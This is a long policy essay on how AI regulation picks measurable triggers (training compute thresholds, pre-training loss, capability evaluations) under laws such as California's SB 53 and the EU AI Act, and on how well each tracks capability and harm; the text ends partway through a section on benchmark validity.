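# Which Measurable Properties of AI Systems Can Regulators and Voters Govern By?

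## What makes a property of an AI system legible enough to govern by?

AI regulation is the law that governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and most of it is recent. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems.

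AI laws aim to reduce fraud, discrimination and deaths without needlessly giving up useful technology. Those aims are easier to state than to turn into a legal duty, which must depend on something an official can establish. A statute that required safety tests for "dangerous models" would be circular, because officials would need the test results to know who had to run the tests. Legislators therefore choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about. They use it as a trigger, the measured condition that brings a model, a use or a company under a legal duty.

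Laws often use measurable thresholds to decide what is allowed or who has extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples, including the American cap on lead in children's products at 100 parts per million and the EU's heavier duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. The lead limit tracks harm very directly because lead itself poisons children, while the user count tracks harm less directly. For AI, the link between what is measured and the harm is often weaker still. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) objects that European, American and Chinese rules all assume someone can assess a system's risk before deployment, but none is based on a measurable definition of risk.

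The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applying in stages, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk and separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 51 singles out models with "high impact capabilities", which a model is presumed to have once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply had come late.

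California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every developer of a covered model must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework explaining which catastrophic risks they test for and what they will do about them. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The operation count that determines which models are covered does not measure either kind of harm.

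### What a measure leaves out

A property is legible to the degree that an outsider can observe, check and compare it without relying on the developer's word. (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "legibility" in another sense, for whether people can understand an AI agent's decisions.) The political use of the term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes the premodern state as "partially blind" because its officials knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. Officials responded by imposing permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, which replaced varied local customs with standard systems that an outsider could understand. Scott compares the results to abridged maps, which show only the parts of reality that interest officials.

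Scott's best-known example, which he retells in an essay for Cato Unbound, is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The crown wanted to know how much revenue its forests could yield each year. Foresters sorted trees into five size classes, used the geometry of cones to estimate the timber in each class, counted a sample plot and worked out tables of sustainable yield. The tables left out the foliage that villagers fed to animals, the fruit and nuts, the kindling, the bark for medicines, and nearly all the other plants and wildlife. Foresters then replanted the forest to suit the tables, with one species of one age in straight rows. Yields were excellent for most of a century. Then the soil became depleted, and disease and storms did far more damage than they had to the old mixed woodland.

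The omissions did limited harm on paper, but people ruined the forest when they rebuilt it to fit the measure. A French tax on windows and doors went wrong in a similar way. Its inventor presumably reasoned that larger houses have more openings, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account rural health suffered for more than a century. Economists call the general principle Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Once people have a stake in a measure, they change the number without changing what it stood for, and the measure loses its value.

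Scott also credits the same simplifications with making public-health measures and poor relief possible. The great disasters in his book, such as forced collectivization, also required an uncritical faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. A reporting threshold in a Californian statute operates under very different conditions, but two questions from his work still apply to any measure: what does it omit, and how will people behave once it has consequences?

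Dean Ball, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, applied the idea to AI in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball writes that generative AI caught the federal government off guard in 2022 and that officials needed a way to make it legible. In his account, Western policymakers soon converged on compute thresholds, which are triggers set at a fixed amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Ball follows Scott in treating legibility as neither good nor bad in itself. He objects to compute thresholds mainly because developers already have strong commercial reasons to use less compute.

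The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts from the same book but favours a threshold. Older AI systems, such as loan-scoring software, were easy for a state to see because they were built into the products of identifiable firms. General-purpose models have no fixed use, scientists cannot yet explain how they work, and trade secrecy covers most of what their makers know. Hadfield and two co-authors therefore proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models with the government. They set the starting threshold just beyond the largest model of the day because the state's knowledge ended there, not because they thought danger began there. This approach is underrated, because a registry's trigger only has to track what officials don't know, which is much easier to track than harm.

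### From computation to consequences

Most triggers have to do more than that, and how well they can do it depends on where the measured property lies in a causal chain. Developers use inputs such as compute and data to train a model, which gives it capability, meaning what it can do. People then use the model, and that use has good and bad consequences.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to risk because information is lost at each step between them. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get different models, because their data, algorithms and later refinements differ. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), more compute predictably lowers a model's loss (its average error on the training task), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk.

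People choose how to use an AI system's capabilities. The same writing skill can produce a phishing email or honest marketing copy, and detailed knowledge of virology could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that rules aimed early in the chain from capability to use are blunter, and suit the rare harms that are recognizable without context, such as child sexual abuse material. Rules aimed later can be more exact, but someone has to monitor individual uses, which is difficult at scale.

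The last link, from use to outcome, depends on people and institutions that no test of a model includes. A phishing email sent to a company with good login security may achieve nothing. It is hard to dispute that a measurement of the model alone will predict outcomes poorly when the surroundings vary a great deal. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the stronger claim that risk emerges from interaction and is not a fixed property of an artefact. Applied strictly, this would rule out most product standards. The limit on lead in toys is worth having, even though the harm depends on whether a child chews the toy.

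Predictive power falls quickly across a chain of links, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, that the relationships are linear, and that each stage depends only on the one before it. The correlation between inputs and outcomes is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so inputs account for only about a quarter of the variation in outcomes (0.51 squared is 0.26). Real links are less tidy, and the correlation can be higher than this calculation suggests. For example, a company that has spent heavily on training will probably market the result hard, so compute may predict wide use for reasons unrelated to capability.

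*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers limiting the risk of harm directly. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A similar limit would in principle be the ideal trigger for AI, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Capability is a worse proxy for harm but easier to evaluate, and compute is the worst proxy of the three but the easiest to measure. The easier measures are also available earlier. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test capability only once there is a model, and learns about effects on the public only after release, when it may be too late to prevent them.

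In the report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in 2024, Bommasani and colleagues write that thresholds must strike "pragmatic compromises" between the theoretical constructs that ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure in practice. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold sets a cutoff on whatever happens to be quantifiable. By default, they advise matching the metric to the purpose. Headcount or revenue suits a rule meant to spare start-ups, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse of a particular capability, and the number of users suits one meant to watch models on which many people depend. They also want legislators to keep the power to replace the metric, not just adjust the number. The framing is sound, though it leaves open how poor a compromise a legislator should accept.

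### Six tests

Heim and Koessler attribute six useful features to training compute, five of which can be used to test any measure. Bommasani and colleagues, building on earlier writing about thresholds, single out three of those five. Neither list includes whether an ordinary person could understand the measure, which matters when voters have to use it.

1. Can anyone measure it? Compute does well here. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10^26 is what roughly 10,000 such chips would do in a year. Fairness does badly: researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of it, many of them mutually exclusive.
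2. Can an outsider check it? A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer bought. The size of a training dataset may be invisible to everyone but the developer. An earlier New York rule left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and the result was a widespread absence of any visible compliance.
3. Is it known early enough? A developer who learns only after release that a model is over the line cannot go back and document the training data properly.
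4. Is it hard to game? Heim and Koessler's case for compute is that a developer who cuts it to escape a duty will generally get a weaker model, and so gives up some of what made the model risky. Windows in a French farmhouse had no such safeguard.
5. Does it track outcomes?
6. Can a non-specialist understand it? A million users is a plain fact. To most readers 10^26 looks barely larger than 10^25, and it is ten times larger.

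California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

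Passing four of the six tests is not enough to make a property fit to govern by. The length of a model's name, for example, is measurable, public, known early and clear to everybody, but regulating by it would make no sense.

### Regulators and voters

A regulator with technical staff and the power to demand documents can use a measure the public doesn't understand. It can ask how a company arrived at a number, hire someone to repeat the calculation, and keep the answer confidential. Even for a regulator, some facts are much easier to establish than others. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an agency can readily see whether a company submitted a model for review, but it usually takes an audit or a whistleblower to uncover whether the company's internal safety practices match its public promises.

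Voters cannot demand measurements from a company, so they need somebody to publish them in a form that lets them compare companies or years. They also need to know which official or firm is accountable for a bad result. Hadfield deliberately separates voters from regulators. The proposed registry would be confidential, like a tax return, because its goal is legibility to the state, and separate rules could provide public transparency.

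SB 53 splits the information in much the same way. Developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports on their websites, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office will produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. There are decent reasons for this confidentiality, including the security of the systems. But Californians won't be able to learn from the summary which companies had the incidents, so it is a weak basis for holding any particular company to account.

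### How good is good enough

The answer also depends on what happens to a model once it meets the trigger. Two quantities make this dependence exact: recall, the share of dangerous cases that a trigger catches, and precision, the share of caught cases that are dangerous. In an invented example, 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a trigger flags 40 models, including 8 of the 10. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%.

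| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 158 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The trigger catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models, so its recall is 80%. It flags 40 models in total, so its precision is 20%. These figures are tolerable if the trigger leads to a reporting duty, because 32 developers fill in unnecessary forms and officials review most of the dangerous models. They are poor if it leads to a ban, because the state would take 32 harmless products off the market to stop 8 dangerous ones, and would still miss 2.

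A trigger that raises four false alarms for every hit is worth using only if the harm it prevents in each dangerous case is more than four times the burden it imposes in each harmless one. A reporting duty passes this test easily because filling in a form takes little work. A ban deprives users of whatever the model was worth to them. Someone who believes that a single dangerous model could kill thousands may still accept the ban, but the argument is then about the size of the harm rather than the quality of the proxy.

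Legislators can combine the two. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter and then looking more closely at the models it catches. They generally advise against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. In the invented example, if evaluators test the 40 flagged models, correctly identify 7 of the 8 dangerous ones and wrongly classify 3 of the 32 harmless ones as dangerous, restrictions fall on 10 models. Precision rises from 20% to 70%, and recall falls from 80% to 70%. The second stage cannot recover the 2 dangerous models that the first one missed, which is a reason to set the compute threshold low and accept the false alarms.

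In practice, nobody has the data for the table's "Dangerous" column. Precision is easier to estimate than recall because officials can examine the 40 models the trigger flagged. To estimate recall, they would also have to look for danger among the 160 models it did not flag.

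## How well does training compute track capability and harm?

An outsider who knows a language model's size and the amount of data it learned from can estimate its training compute. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Data comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, and predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

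training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 would not cover the model, because its threshold is 10^26, almost three times the compute used.

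Using a model's total parameter count can overestimate its training compute, because many newer models are sparse. Each token passes through only part of the network, and only the active parameters enter the formula. If the model above used 50 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training compute would fall to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

Regulators can check reported training compute against hardware records. An Nvidia A100 chip has a rated speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of them would take about 134 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A cloud company can make this calculation from its rental records without seeing the model or its data. The check is weaker for a developer such as Google, which owns its data centres.

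Heim and Koessler prefer to estimate training compute from model size and the amount of training data, but they consider the exact method unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for tracking the trend, but the method matters to a developer at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because a different estimate could put its model over a 10^26 threshold.

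### Why more compute usually means more capability

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that relate compute to loss, the model's average prediction error. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, where C is compute in FLOP:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is avoidable error, which shrinks by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. The formula gives a loss of about 1.84 at the EU's threshold and 1.80 at California's. Developers have paid tens of millions of dollars for differences of that size, because small reductions in loss have tended to bring useful new abilities.

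A model's abilities improve less smoothly than its loss falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a sum with one wrong digit as a complete failure. The improvement might look gradual on a finer scale. This objection is statistically sound but doesn't help a regulator much, because a computer attack either works or fails. Regulators need to know when a model will go from nearly succeeding to succeeding, and a scaling law doesn't predict that.

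Compute can therefore help predict that the next model will be better in general, but it is much less useful for predicting which dangerous abilities the model will have. For several years, predicting general capability was enough to identify the models that deserved attention. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observed that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

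### The case for a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues favour compute for nearly the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, and add that nobody can train a leading model without a lot of it. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding salaries and experiments. A threshold at either level exempts nearly every university and most start-ups, so regulators don't need a separate test of company size to exempt them.

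Both works recommend using a threshold as a first filter, not as a judgment of safety. Heim and Koessler sensibly add that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duty it triggers should be. A crude proxy can justify requiring notification. It can also justify a precaution, such as stronger security during training, if the developer may drop it once tests show it is unnecessary.

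Transformer argues that measuring danger directly, as some critics prefer, still requires someone to decide which models to test. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive evaluations, which large companies could afford far more easily than small ones. This is the best argument for compute thresholds, and it shows why a law needs an inexpensive first stage. Whether compute is the right filter depends on which models fall below the threshold, because those models never undergo the later tests.

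The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized the reasoning behind compute thresholds in 2024. Ansari (2026) summarizes the critique in *Beyond Training*, writing that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always bring more risk, and that thresholds ignore what developers can do to improve a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give to thresholds. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, so the remaining disagreement is about timing. Hooker warned that thresholds might soon become obsolete, while Heim and Koessler expected them to weaken gradually, if at all.

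In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball contrasts AI developers with banks. American banking law imposes heavier rules on banks that hold more capital, and although this distorts behaviour, banks still want to grow, whereas developers want to spend less on compute. Ball's example is a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment.)

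Heim and Koessler regard such gains as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. The distinction matters for judging a company's conduct, but not for a regulator who wants to know about capable models, because the model is below the threshold either way. Ball probably overstates how much the law adds to the incentive. Even without a reporting duty, a company would prefer a $7 million run to a $70 million run with the same result.

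### The arithmetic of a fixed line

Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that a given capability needs a third as much training compute as it did the year before. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in one year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. About a month later, it will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 as well.

Published estimates of efficiency gains are close to a tripling each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) brings several of them together. One covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Another estimate uses the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a hard science test.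 After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds an efficiency gain of 3.22 times a year. This estimate measures the cost of using models, not of training them, but the paper pools the two because they are close.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7× (pre-training estimate) | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 28 months |
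| 3× (round figure) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 3.22× (estimate from running costs) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 24 months |

The table's figures are more precise than the evidence supports. The pre-training estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for each halving, so the compute needed after two years could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a range of more than tenfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites gains of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models of similar capability and gets a median of about ten times a year, using a method it describes as quite unreliable.

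Algorithmic progress may not happen at a steady annual rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that language models now use. The gains also depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated 22,000-fold progress over ten years, but the figure could be as low as 20-fold for very small models. A regulator who lowered the compute threshold by a fixed percentage every year would lower it too far in periods of slow progress and not far enough after a breakthrough.

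The pace may have picked up recently. OpenAI published its models' pre-training loss in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of that, but a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

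Diminishing returns weaken the line further. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They estimate that the gap in loss between the two is widest a little over three years after the fixed budget could train the world's best model, and then closes. They warn that this may not hold once developers train models on something other than human text, which leading developers now do on a large scale.

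### Capability from outside the pre-training run

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The scaling laws above describe only pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that developers repeat it so often that remeasuring each time would be a burden. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Later training that adds about 1% to the compute count could therefore make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP or more.

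Figures from the companies now show the effect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares pre-training loss with later performance. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces these values for four OpenAI models, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
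|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. These cases show that a rule based on pre-training alone can rank two important models in the wrong order, but Kaplan chose them to make a point, and they don't show that loss is useless in general. The wider trend fits, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth of the best capability scores to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

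OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, which is closer to capability than compute is. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and that a cap on it could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. As oaoage explains, each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. A limit on loss would therefore give up much of the external checking that makes compute attractive to regulators.

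Distillation also hides compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability using little compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs below $6 million, which excluded the cost of training the model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

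A model can also use more compute while it answers (inference compute), by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo warned in early 2025 that governments were writing laws around pre-training just as companies were turning to inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues draw on a hypothesis that training and inference compute multiply each other. If it holds, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses ten times as much compute on each answer would match a model trained with 10^26. In Ansari's more extreme illustration, heavy inference lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. Neither figure was measured, and the amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training surely varies between tasks. Extra attempts help most where a computer can check the answer, as in much of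 mathematics and programming.

Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none of them imposes a duty based on inference compute. Transformer suggests counting both inference and reinforcement learning compute. Counting reinforcement learning is feasible, since developers finish most of it before a model goes on sale. Inference is harder to count because the customer often decides how much compute to use on an answer. The same model could stay under a threshold when a student uses it but exceed it when a bank does, and the developer would not know in advance.

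### What goes into the total

There is no agreed way to count even training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only the final pre-training run. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. SB 53 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project. Casper and colleagues criticize that position as an invitation to creative accounting.

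Whether a model crosses California's threshold can depend on which compute is counted. In a hypothetical project, the developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the final pre-training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data and 2 × 10^25 for versions that it later abandons. Pre-training and reinforcement learning total 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Including synthetic data brings the same model's total to 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold, and including the abandoned versions brings it to 1.25 × 10^26.

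Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the compute they use on a project, including compute for teacher models and discarded versions, and to submit an itemized report that an auditor can check. They would exempt free, openly available models and data made by others, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. They would also exempt work that only reduces risk, such as filtering child sexual abuse material from the training data, so that the law does not penalize it. This second exemption will cause arguments, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Still, the broad count is the better starting point because it gives developers less room to move compute from counted activities to exempt ones.

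### What the lines catch

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and argues that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

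Adding reinforcement learning to the count, the easiest repair, would not bring these models over the line, because the figure already includes it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified this. The claim covers only "most" models, though, and in a reply to that post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Even so, California's line now separates some frontier models from others, which it was not meant to do.

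Cloud providers, or auditors with access to the records, could in principle check training compute. But developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, so the public has mostly relied on guesses. Nesov had used prices and chip performance to estimate about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a group of Claude Opus models, but after the disclosure now thinks some of them probably fell below 10^26. For those models, the careful estimate appears to have been at least three times too high.

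The statement serves Anthropic's interests because it advertises how efficiently the company trains. But McCandlish also supports lowering the threshold to 10^25, which the company expects would affect it more than most competitors. He says that because regulation relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, it did not cover an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Some capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, while growing training budgets bring more models above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's supply of AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in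 brackets.

| Models above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

When the forecasts were made in April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 and 2 were above 10^26. The method reproduces past counts well. It gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, compared with 24 in the database it used, and its intervals contain the observed numbers for 2020 to 2023. The database omits many less prominent models, which biases the forecasts downwards. But McCandlish's statement suggests that the median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 may be too high, if one of the leading developers released mostly models below that threshold in 2026. One company's practice is not enough to establish this, and it doesn't affect the forecast for 10^25, because Anthropic's models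 could still be above that threshold.

Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold in response depends on the danger they are worried about. Suppose they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, that first appears in models trained with 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, a model trained with that much compute will be at least as capable, so models above the threshold will still deserve attention. But a growing number of equally capable models will fall below it. Recall will therefore drop, and legislators would need to lower the threshold to cover those models.

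If the worry is instead about abilities nobody has seen before, only the newest and strongest models matter. A fixed compute threshold then catches more and more ordinary models, so its precision falls unless the threshold is raised. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that rises automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. They expect it to catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year at the median, which a regulator could plan for. However, this approach depends on the assumption that the strongest models are among those trained with the most compute, which looks much weaker after McCandlish's statement.

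Ball described this dilemma in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, arguing that a rising compute threshold would cover only the largest firms while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities, and that a fixed one would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight. The essay therefore opposes using compute to trigger regulation of models, though Ball would accept reporting requirements at the frontier. Ball agrees with Heim and Koessler on reporting, but they disagree about whether high training compute should also oblige a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities.

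### From capability to realized harm

A measure could predict capability well and still predict harm poorly, and there is very little evidence on how closely harm follows capability. Heim and Koessler use measurements to link compute to loss, but they link capability to risk mostly by argument. They argue that people can misuse a stronger model for worse things and will rely on it in more important settings. They also list other factors that determine the outcome, including how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an emergency, none of which depends on how a developer trained the model.

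More training compute could either increase or decrease the harm from accidents. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick, which reduces harm per use. But people then trust it with higher-stakes tasks, so each remaining mistake does more harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no data show which effect is larger.

Compute is the wrong measure for some harms. Transformer defends compute thresholds but accepts that they are poorly suited to dealing with non-consensual sexual imagery or racial bias. A model of any size can infringe copyright or privacy, so Heim and Koessler would apply copyright and privacy rules to every general-purpose model. Hyperdimensional notes that Biden's executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP but used 10^23 for models trained on DNA or RNA data. This thousandfold difference implies that the same amount of compute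 can carry very different risks depending on the subject.

A proper test would match recorded harms to the models involved and compare them with training compute, after adjusting for use. The adjustment can reverse the answer. If a model trained with 10^26 operations had 500 million users and 500 serious incidents, and one trained with 10^24 had 1 million users and 10 incidents, the larger model would have 50 times as many incidents, but the smaller one would have ten times as many per user. Researchers would need usage figures, as well as compute totals that companies rarely publish. Even with both, they could study only the more common harms. The catastrophes that compute thresholds are meant to prevent are too rare to show a correlation, so the case for using thresholds to prevent them will still rest on what models can do in tests.

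## Do evaluation scores predict what happens outside the test?

Legislators who want a measure more closely tied to harm than training compute is usually turn to evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The term covers four kinds of evidence, which differ in cost and in how much of the outside world they include.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Writing one can be expensive. METR (2026), in a post on the lessons of a laboratory trial, puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Running one takes little computing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, or about six weeks on a single chip.

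Dangerous-capability tests measure abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computers or working with pathogens. Some are question-and-answer benchmarks on these subjects. Others give the model tools and have it carry out tasks. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), for example, models attempt tasks that need both biology and programming, and human experts provide a comparison. Finding those experts adds to the cost.

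Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when it could act differently, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or relies on a stereotype. They are no harder to run than other benchmarks, but people disagree much more about the right answers.

Trials compare what people achieve with and without the model, and researchers call the difference "uplift". The trial in METR's post, run by the non-profit Active Site, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It cost less than the more expensive of the two benchmarks, but anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model, whereas a trial needs new participants. Only trials include the people who will use the model, so they are the best check on the other three.

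### What a score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on AIME and still fail on similar problems with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each benchmark's subject was defined, how its tasks were chosen and how the answers were scored. They found at least one weakness in almost every benchmark.

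| Flaw | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Did not use complete real-world tasks | more than 90% |
| Compared models without error margins or statistical tests | 84% |
| Gave no evidence of construct validity | 47% |
| Used a contested definition (among those that gave one) | 48% |
| Chose at least some tasks because they were easy to get | 27% |

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies develop and use without publishing them at a conference, including many tests for dangerous capabilities.

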